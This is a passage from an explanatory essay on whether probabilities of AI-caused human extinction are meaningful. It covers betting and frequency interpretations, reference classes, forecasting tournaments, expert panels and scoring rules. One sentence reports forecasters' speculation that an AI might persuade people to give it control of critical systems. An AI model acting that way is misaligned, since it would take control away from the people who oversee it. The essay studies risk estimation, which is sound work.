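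The strict view also causes problems for people who assess ordinary risks. The European Food Safety Authority explains in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* that this view provides no way to express doubts about poor data or extrapolation, which are often important in food safety. According to the National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, a frequentist needs hard data on the basic events, preferably a lot of it, to carry out a probabilistic risk assessment. Someone who rejects extinction probabilities on these grounds should also reject WASH-1400, which relied on judgement wherever records were lacking.

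### Probability as a betting price

The philosopher Frank Ramsey set aside the frequency theory in *Truth and Probability* (1926) and studied degrees of belief instead. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti later defined these through bets. A person's probability for an event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket for £10 that pays £100 if there is a white Christmas has a subjective probability of 10% for that event.

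The prices have to be consistent with each other. Suppose Maria is pricing tickets on a football match that each pay £100 if they win. She values a ticket on a home win at £30, a ticket on a draw at £25, and a ticket that pays out on either result at £65. An acquaintance sells her the combined ticket for £65 and buys the two separate ones from her for £55 in total. She is now £10 poorer, and will stay £10 poorer whatever the result. If the home side wins or draws, she collects £100 on the combined ticket and pays out £100 on one of the others. If it loses, none of the tickets pays out.

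Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*. Maria can avoid it by obeying the rules of probability, under which the combined ticket must cost £55. Prices that obey these rules are called *coherent*.

Coherence applies to extinction too. A person who gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 cannot coherently give 15% by 2030. But this requirement is weak, because someone who says 0.01% and someone who says 95% can both be coherent. Hájek points out that a theory that requires only coherence has nothing like truth, a standard for checking beliefs against the world. Ramsey's standard was calibration, which compares beliefs with frequencies. If a person tends to assume that yellow toadstools are unwholesome, their best degree of belief that a given one is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. A probability of AI extinction cannot be checked this way because there are no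 similar cases from which to calculate a frequency.

Nobody could collect on a bet that AI will cause human extinction, either. Hájek reports that during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid £1 million if the world ended. Such a bet is worthless to the person who holds it whether the chance of winning is 1% or 90%, so we can't infer how likely someone thinks extinction is from what they would pay for it.

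One way round this is to pay the pessimist first. Suppose Ben, who puts extinction by 2036 at 10%, borrows £90 and agrees to repay it in ten years if people are still around. At 4% interest he would normally owe £133. Since he sees a 10% chance of never having to repay, he should be willing to promise up to £148, which is equivalent to an interest rate of 5.1%. Lenders' rates differ by that much for many reasons, such as doubts about whether the borrower will keep his job, so it would be very hard to infer Ben's beliefs about AI from the terms of his loan.

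### Which cases count

Frequencies also have a weakness, because they depend on the choice of reference class. Hájek, for example, is a male non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname. Each of these groups may have a different survival rate, so a frequentist can't give a single probability that he will live to 80.

Insurers manage despite this because they have many customers. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem when many predictions are made at once, although they can't solve it for any one individual. An insurer that sorts 100,000 drivers by age and type of car can check at the end of the year whether the sorting helped, but extinction is a single case, so a forecast of it can't be checked this way.

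The choice of class can therefore determine the answer almost entirely. One person might count major technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity. With 20 such technologies, the rule of three only puts the risk from each below about 15%, which is consistent with Hubinger's 10%. The count also could not have included an extinction, because nobody would have survived to make it. Another person might count the other human species that once lived alongside ours, all of which are extinct. The first class points towards 0% and the second towards 100%, and neither includes the kind of AI whose risk is being estimated.

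The difficulty remains even if we call the probability a degree of belief. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) argues that the real problem is to understand which objective considerations should constrain our beliefs. For a car insurer, these are mostly accident records, but people disagree about which considerations should constrain beliefs about AI extinction.

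### How risk analysts combined the two ideas

Nuclear safety analysts needed both frequencies and degrees of belief, because they had plenty of records for pumps but very few for meltdowns. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argued that the frequency and belief schools were both right but were using the word "probability" for different things. They reserved "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a person's degree of confidence.

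One way to give the probability scale a meaning is to compare it with drawing from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability is as confident that it will happen as they are of drawing a coupon numbered 100 or lower. This comparison works for extinction because, unlike a bet, it doesn't require anyone to survive to collect winnings.

They then combined the two ideas as a *probability of frequency*. Suppose an analyst doesn't know whether a new pump fails once in 100 starts or once in 1,000, and considers these equally likely. The failure rate is a frequency, which the analyst could discover by starting the pump many thousands of times. The 50% given to each rate describes only what the analyst knows. The chance that the pump fails at the next start is:

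0.5 × 1/100 + 0.5 × 1/1,000 = 0.0055, or 0.55%

A real assessment uses a curve covering every plausible failure rate, and analysts revise it with Bayes' theorem as the plant's own records come in. The single figure of 0.55% leaves out how unsure the analyst is about the rate. This is why Kaplan and Garrick objected to summarising a risk in one number.

They also answered critics of WASH-1400 who worried about accidents nobody had thought of. They said analysts should add a category called "other" and estimate its frequency as they would for any category, starting from the evidence that no such accident has happened yet. This at least forces analysts to write down a figure for the accidents they haven't identified. But with so little evidence, the figure will depend mostly on what they believed beforehand.

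George Apostolakis, who had earlier used Bayes' theorem to combine WASH-1400 with operating experience, took the subjective view further in 1990. He wrote that "probability is always a measure of degree of belief" (quoted in Flage, Aven and colleagues, 2014, *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*). He thought that distinctions between kinds of probability were merely convenient for studying complicated systems. The same paper quotes the statistician Robert Winkler, who argued that even a relative frequency requires assumptions that are ultimately subjective. One such assumption is the choice of reference class.

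On this view, a hunch was not necessarily as good as an assessment. Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, called peer review essential to the process and argued that quantitative assessments complement traditional safety methods. Still, outsiders can easily miss the subjective element. Watson (1994), in *The meaning of probability in probabilistic safety analysis*, observed that people often take the probabilities in a safety analysis to be physical properties of the plant.

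Kaplan and Garrick's distinction is useful for AI because a 10% extinction probability can describe two different beliefs. One researcher might think the outcome depends on chance events, such as which company builds advanced AI first, so that about one in ten imagined reruns of the decade would end in extinction. Another might give a 10% chance that the methods for controlling advanced AI don't work, in which case either nearly all the reruns would end in extinction or nearly none would. Better research on control methods could resolve the second researcher's uncertainty, but not the first's, because that comes from chance.

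### Three ways to justify a probability

If Apostolakis is right, an extinction estimate is a legitimate probability. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mostly accept this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events, or to people forecasting AI extinction as an academic exercise, but they object to governments relying on the results. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence before taking it seriously, and that people should do the same with AI.

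They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic: point to past cases, derive the probability from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Past cases are a very good basis for estimating the probability of a coin flip and a good enough one for car accidents, where a different dataset might change an insurer's estimate by something like 20%. They are less reliable for political events. To estimate the chance that Greece would leave the eurozone in 2015, a forecaster could have looked at failed negotiations, countries leaving international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI extinction differs from these cases only in degree, but they think the difference is enormous. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. In their view, none of these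 can be used to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Narayanan and Kapoor's real-world example is asteroid impacts. No human has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Data from nuclear weapons tests, together with some assumptions from physics, then indicate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin global agriculture.

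Extrapolation is much less trustworthy without physics to support it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls followed a clear mathematical pattern, and extending it to a death toll of the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that an attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. But that means extrapolating seven orders of magnitude beyond the data. If the curve bends slightly downwards over that range, the probability falls by a factor of 1,000 or more, and we have no theory of terrorism to predict whether it does.

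Forecasters of AI extinction have neither the physics nor the 13,000 cases to work from. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain that developers produce today's systems by fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data, so unlike a turbine's designer, they have no complete blueprint from which to predict how a system will behave. Some forecasters have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions far shakier than those behind the asteroid models, and add that such estimates don't address loss of control.

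An asteroid estimate also has a clear baseline. As a reader commented under their essay, it can give the chance of an impact if nobody does anything. With AI, it is hard to say what "doing nothing" would mean, because there is no danger unless people build it, and the companies that build it also try to make it controllable, since customers want products that follow instructions.

The remaining option is a subjective probability based on judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In their view, a forecaster who relies on judgement still needs cases or a theory, but is excused from explaining which ones they used. They argue that a good record on other questions, which would normally make up for a missing explanation, doesn't do so here, because skill at predicting elections does not carry over to an event so unlike an election, and the usual scoring methods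 can't detect a forecaster who overestimates very rare risks.

### Why governments need reasons

Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a higher standard than private forecasters. A tipster at a horse race does not have to explain the odds, since anyone can ignore them. A government has to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and in a liberal democracy it should not limit their freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden the companies and individuals who benefit from open models.

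Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on people who use high extinction estimates to argue for restrictions. Those people must justify their estimates and respond to the suspicion that they are inflated. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but find these less persuasive and consider them outside the scope of their essay. They recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

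That last claim is hard to reconcile with the rest. Another reader asked under the essay whether the uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse, and a sensible policy should also hold up if the risk turns out to be high. Kaplan and Garrick made a similar point about nuclear power in 1981. Every risk analysis is incomplete, including that of whatever people would build instead of a reactor, so incompleteness alone is not an argument for or against reactors.

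The requirement to give reasons is stronger, but it applies to more than restrictions. A government that lets a company expose everyone to a possibly lethal risk has also made a decision that affects people who never agreed to it. *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks* argues that the probabilities used to judge such cases should be degrees of belief constrained by the evidence available at the time. By that standard, a regulator shouldn't require a frequency before taking a danger seriously, but it can ask a forecaster to explain how they arrived at the 10%.

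Ignorance does not justify a high number either. titotal imagines asking a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so 5% is about 700 times too high. A person who says 10% for AI extinction because "nobody really knows" may be making the same mistake, though that reason would not justify saying 0.001% either.

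### What forecasting a unique event can achieve

Defenders of extinction forecasts reply that people can't avoid judging how likely such events are. Anyone who calls a risk "negligible" or a policy "unnecessary" has made such a judgement, and a number would at least let others see how large a risk they mean.

Numbers also make it possible to check whether someone's beliefs fit together. Suppose a sceptic puts extinction at one in a million, while a pessimist says 10%. Both also state the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic says 1% and the pessimist 80%. If X is extinction and E is the attack, the rules of probability require that:

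P(X | E) ≤ P(X) / P(E)

So if the attack happens, the sceptic's extinction estimate can rise to at most 1 in 10,000, and the pessimist's to at most 12.5%. A sceptic who says 5% after the attack has changed their estimate by more than the attack alone can explain. The attack would also be some evidence that the pessimist understands AI better, though Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that predicting a blackout is not the same as predicting human extinction.

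Forecasts of one-off events can be useful. In December 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% in the middle of that month, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, when some commentators were still saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. But wars have happened before, the troops were visible in satellite images, and the outcome was known within three months. One success also proves little about calibration. The case shows that an event with unique details can still be forecast, but that isn't enough to justify estimates of extinction risk.

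### Equal probabilities, unequal evidence

Two people can state the same probability based on very different amounts of evidence. Statisticians can show the difference with a *beta distribution*, a curve that describes someone's beliefs about an unknown failure rate. Beta(*a*, *b*) roughly represents the beliefs of someone whose evidence is worth *a* failures and *b* successes, and its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

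Imagine a company with two models of delivery drone. For a prototype that has barely flown, its engineers' beliefs follow Beta(1, 9). For an old model with thousands of deliveries behind it, they follow Beta(1000, 9000). The average is 10% in both cases, so the engineers give each drone a 10% chance of failing on its next delivery. They then send each one out ten times, and nothing goes wrong. Each success adds one to *b*:

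Prototype: 1 / (1 + 9 + 10) = 5%

Old model: 1000 / (1000 + 9000 + 10) ≈ 9.99%

| | Prototype | Old model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting beliefs | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(1000, 9000) |
| Chance of failure on the next delivery | 10% | 10% |
| Range that holds the true rate with 95% probability | 0.3% to 34% | 9.4% to 10.6% |
| Chance of failure after ten successes | 5% | 9.99% |
| Chance of failure if the first new delivery fails instead | 18% | 10.01% |

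A customer sending one parcel has no reason to prefer either drone. A manager choosing between them for an order of 500 should care a great deal about the difference, because a few weeks of testing could show that the prototype is much better or worse than 10%, while further tests of the old model would be a waste of time.

There are no such trials for AI extinction. A year in which humanity survives is weak evidence about systems nobody has built yet, and people will disagree about how much smaller accidents or tests of existing models should change the estimate.

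The prototype lacks what the economist John Maynard Keynes called the *weight* of an argument, meaning the amount of evidence it rests on. In his *Treatise on Probability* of 1921, he wrote that new evidence can make a conclusion more or less probable, but always increases the argument's weight. Ten good deliveries halved the prototype's chance of failure and doubled the weight behind it. Keynes also held that not every argument has a probability that can be given a number, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

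Some philosophers and statisticians therefore prefer *imprecise probabilities*, which represent a belief as a range. Someone might put the probability of extinction between 0.1% and 30%, then narrow the range as they learn more. Peden (2018) uses imprecise probabilities to measure Keynes's weight. A range expresses thin evidence more candidly than a single figure, but someone still has to choose its ends. Flage and colleagues note that experts may find it no easier to agree on a lower and an upper probability than on one number.

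Very wide ranges can also prevent learning, an objection that *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* traces to the philosophers Roger White and Aron Vallinder. Suppose the drone company's engineers refuse to rule out any beta curve. However many successful deliveries they observe, some curves will have started with so much weight on failure that they still give a chance of failure close to 100%, while others will give one near zero. The range therefore stays at 0% to 100%. To learn anything, the engineers have to exclude some curves at the start, and that again takes judgement.

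### Same arithmetic, different grounds

Extinction probabilities and engineering failure rates follow the same rules, and people can use both to make decisions. Gowers, who says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk, still calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. The multiplication is correct for a world of just over eight billion people. But the 0.1% is a supposition, and because it is multiplied by billions of lives, even a small error in it changes the answer by millions. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about how this could affect policy. An expected loss calculated from a 1% risk of catastrophe could justify stopping AI development altogether, even if nobody can say why the risk is 1% and not 0.01%.

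The two kinds of number are usually supported in different ways. An engineer asked to defend a failure rate can produce test records and a model that a rival can rerun with different assumptions. A researcher who puts the probability of AI extinction at 10% can produce arguments, some experiments on today's systems and perhaps a list of findings that would change their mind. These are real reasons that a critic can examine, but they don't support 10% over 2% or 40% the way a long launch record supports a specific failure rate for a rocket. Flage and colleagues recommend that analysts always give decision-makers the background knowledge along with the probability, including for engineering risks.

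## How far apart are the estimates, and do track records show whom to trust?

People usually judge a number they can't check against records or derive from a theory by who gave it and how often that person has been right. Track records would help with extinction probabilities if good forecasters agreed, or if the more accurate ones tended to give higher estimates, or lower ones, than the rest. Most of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events.

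### Four months of argument

In 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, 169 people took part between June and October. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. The organisers offered them money for explanations that changed other people's minds.

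Paying for accuracy was harder, because a forecaster who is right about 2100 would have to wait 78 years for the prize, and nobody could pay it after an extinction. The organisers therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting each other's forecasts. Suppose Nadia earns a bonus if her answer is close to the median answer of a group of skilled forecasters, who are scored the same way and whose answers she cannot see. If she expects them to research the question carefully, her best guess at their answer is whatever careful research suggests, so she has a reason to do the research herself. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring on questions about the effects of Covid-19 policies.

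They doubt that the method works for AI extinction. It assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that forecasters have no easier way to guess what others will say. But effort helps little if there is hardly any evidence to find, and Nadia could now repeat the tournament medians that the institute has published. Answers in a future tournament might then converge without anyone having learned anything.

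The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as high. People within each group disagreed even more. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave answers too close to zero to read on the published chart.

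Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because no result would arrive in time to prove them wrong. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if those participants thought the danger would come from AI systems that don't exist yet.

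The participants also had little evidence to offer each other. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the written explanations and found speculation instead of quantitative models. Some forecasters thought an AI might persuade people to give it control of critical systems, or cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Others were less worried because an AI might look for resources in space rather than on Earth.

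Part of the gap came from different views about when advanced AI would arrive. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters more than quadrupled their extinction estimate if they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) or something similarly transformative would exist by 2070. That would raise it from 0.38% to somewhat over 1.5%, still about half of the experts' figure. The rest of the gap must come mostly from different views about what happens once such AI exists.

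The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. (The term usually includes permanent ruin even if some humans survive.) The organisers had picked participants for their disagreement, so this gap of more than 160 times is weak evidence of how much experts in general disagree. But the participants still disagreed after having a chance to examine each other's reasons in detail, largely because of broader differences in worldview that had little to do with AI.

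### The estimates in 2026

The institute now also runs a standing panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

The experts' answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave AI catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one.

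| Median forecast of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Panel experts, without assuming a scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The last row comes from the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026. Every week, four leading AI models search the web and give probabilities with short explanations, and the dashboard shows the median probability. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the models' first forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. These forecasts are not independent of human opinion, because the models learned from human writing and can find published forecasts online.

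None of the figures in the table is an extinction probability. A catastrophe here would kill more than 800 million people but might leave over seven billion alive. Someone who gives it a 10% chance, and thinks that one in five such catastrophes would kill everybody, puts extinction at 2%. The panel's 10% therefore does not mean that experts have become more worried since the tournament, when they gave extinction a 3% chance. It also does not support Hubinger's "more than 10%", which was for the death of everyone by 2036. Even in the rapid scenario, the median panel expert gave catastrophe only a 5% chance by 2050.

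Forecasting specialists also confuse these events. The institute's post introducing the dashboard presents Dario Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction, although Amodei gave that figure for a less clearly defined disaster.

The estimates are much higher for a much smaller disaster. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the general public 35%. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts on this question, so they do not play down every kind of harm from AI. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

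The definition of a disaster also explains the high figures from a survey of 272 experts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they judged all 24 kinds of AI risk more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic harm, even if organisations took cost-effective precautions. Without new precautions, they gave 18 of the risks a chance above 10% within five years. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* explains that "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, so a financial crash with no deaths could qualify.

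Even so, the survey's answers are hard to reconcile with the panel's. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely within five years. The panel's experts gave at most a one in four chance of the smaller disaster they were asked about by 2031. Part of the gap may arise because the survey's risks overlap and "intangible harm" may cover a great deal, but the two groups probably also disagree about the next few years.

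Other surveys ask researchers for their views but not for a probability. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and concluded that existential threat was not the main worry for most of them. This is compatible with the 5% or 10% researchers give when asked for a number, because a person may think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

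A survey can also miss people who reject its premises. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). If many sceptics did the same, the published median is too high. But concern among researchers extends beyond people who campaign about safety. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

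### Who was right about the near future?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field did almost equally well. The best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart in accuracy, a difference that could easily be chance.

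Both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. Four of the questions were about AI systems' results on three standard tests and the date of their first gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
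| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have got all four of these wrong, so they are not separate mistakes. But the mistake was large, and forecasters kept making it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against the following 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had again underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months took six to 18.

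Superforecasters did much worse than the experts on AI but as well overall, because they tended to expect less change, which helped them in other fields. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while experts predicted $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Their forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was also lower than the experts', and the true amount was far lower than either. Two simple algorithms, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

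In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who took these extinction estimates seriously to prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that subject experts forecast less well than trained forecasters. The near-tie between the two groups removes much of the reason for that preference. The superforecasters' error about how fast AI improves also matters because they had said that the early arrival of advanced AI would more than quadruple the risk. Even then, their estimate would have been well below the experts', and someone can misjudge the pace of AI progress but still be right about whether people can control it.

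The institute also looked for a direct connection between accuracy and pessimism. It sorted participants into four groups by their scores on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero. These results don't support dismissing either the worried participants or the sceptics as bad forecasters. The study could have missed a weak connection, though, because 38 questions give noisy scores and the participants were fairly similar in skill.

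### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Few forecasts of the distant future are old enough to score. Philip Tetlock, who helped run the tournament, asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2022).

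They used the *Brier score*, which is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a 90% forecast of something that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others. On borders, specialists had no advantage, averaging 0.097 against 0.092, and everyone's accuracy fell faster as the forecasts reached further ahead.

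So some experts can forecast 25 years ahead on at least some subjects. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a fair chance. About 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change over 25 years, and specialists could study how other countries had built a bomb or broken apart in the past. AI extinction has no earlier cases to study, and nobody knows whether expertise in AI is more like expertise in nuclear proliferation or in borders.

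The study also could not have measured the disagreement in the 2022 tournament. Its forecasters had to answer in steps of 10%, and Tetlock had told them to round any probability closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would both have been recorded as zero.

One of the 1997 questions resembles extinction more closely. Tetlock asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. Proliferation specialists put this at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. No such attack took place, so the specialists got the better scores. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had begun before 2007, the specialists would have done worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. For the next 100 years, the two groups gave almost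 the same probability, 40% and 42%, so a better track record would not help anyone choose between them.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute says that a model matched superforecasters on the institute's own test, ForecastBench, in July 2026. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest. The leading AI forecasters are usually specialised systems, and general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

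The dashboard's 12.3% for catastrophe comes from general-purpose models, so they are close to the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But Alexander argues that researchers still have to learn how this success declines on less traditional questions. The four models' estimates for 2050 also differ by a factor of five. They should be much closer if a good short-range record were enough to make long-range forecasts reliable.

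### Why a good score says little about rare events

Forecasts of rare events would have a further problem even if forecasting skill carried over perfectly from one subject to another. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate it with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G's answer for a one-in-a-million event is 10,000 times too high. How many questions would both have to answer before F had a 95% chance of getting the better score?

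Their answer is about a hundred million with the *logarithmic score*, which penalises a forecaster by −ln(*f*), where *f* is the probability they gave to what happened. With the Brier score, it is about a trillion. However, a footnote to their essay shows that these figures assume F and G answer *different* questions. Most of the difference between F's and G's scores is then luck, because one of them gets easier questions or more predictable outcomes. If they answer the same questions, as everyone can in a tournament, F and G agree on 99% of them and get identical scores there, which removes most of the luck.

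The calculation for shared questions is short. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01 and *p* for the true probability. When *p* is below ε, F's expected advantage on the question is:

*p* × ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε))

Averaged over all the questions, including the 99% on which the advantage is zero, this comes to about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question. The variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4, which gives a standard deviation of 0.005. After *N* questions F's expected lead is 0.000025 × *N*, with a typical scatter of 0.005 × √*N*. For F to be ahead with 95% probability, the lead must be 1.645 times the scatter:

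0.000025 × *N* = 1.645 × 0.005 × √*N*, so √*N* ≈ 329 and *N* ≈ 108,000

The same method gives about 80,000 for the Brier score. Shared questions therefore reduce the number needed by a factor of about a thousand for the logarithmic score and about ten million for the Brier score.

A hundred thousand questions is still far more than human forecasters could answer. The tournament's accuracy study used 38. With 38 questions, there is a 68% chance that none has a true probability below 1%, and then F and G get exactly the same score.

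Narayanan and Kapoor go too far, though, when they call this kind of overestimate undetectable. F and G agree on nearly all of the 108,000 questions, so those questions don't help distinguish them. If every question had a true probability between 0 and 1%, about 1,100 would be enough. If the events were one-in-a-million events, G would predict 1% each time and none would happen. After 300 such questions, the chance of seeing no events would be only 5% if G's probabilities were right, by the same rule of three that engineers use for parts that have never failed. People would tire of answering hundreds of questions about bank failures and volcanic eruptions, but researchers could run such a test on AI models.

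It would show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare events in general. It would not show whether they exaggerate this one. AI extinction by 2100 is a single question, and the only outcome anyone could observe is that it did not happen. Suppose someone today thinks the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally likely to be the right figure. If humanity reaches 2100 safely, they should revise the chance that the superforecasters were right from 50% to:

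0.9962 / (0.9962 + 0.97) ≈ 50.7%

Seventy-four years of survival would leave them almost exactly where they started.

The scoring rule may also influence what people report. Under the logarithmic score, someone who says 0% suffers an infinite penalty if the event happens, which no later success can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an unsure forecaster should therefore choose the higher end of their range, though they acknowledge in another footnote that the score rewards reporting the average. A person who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should say about 5%, since 10% would score worse on their own beliefs. But 5% is 500 times the lower figure, so even an honest average can sound much more alarming than an estimate the person considers just as plausible as 10%.

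Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for cataclysms. They see its heavy penalty as an advantage because society has more to lose when forecasters miss a cataclysm than when they raise a false alarm. That is reasonable for a warning system, but a system that tolerates false alarms is a poor source for a number that people will compare with an aircraft's measured crash rate.

### Learning from smaller harms

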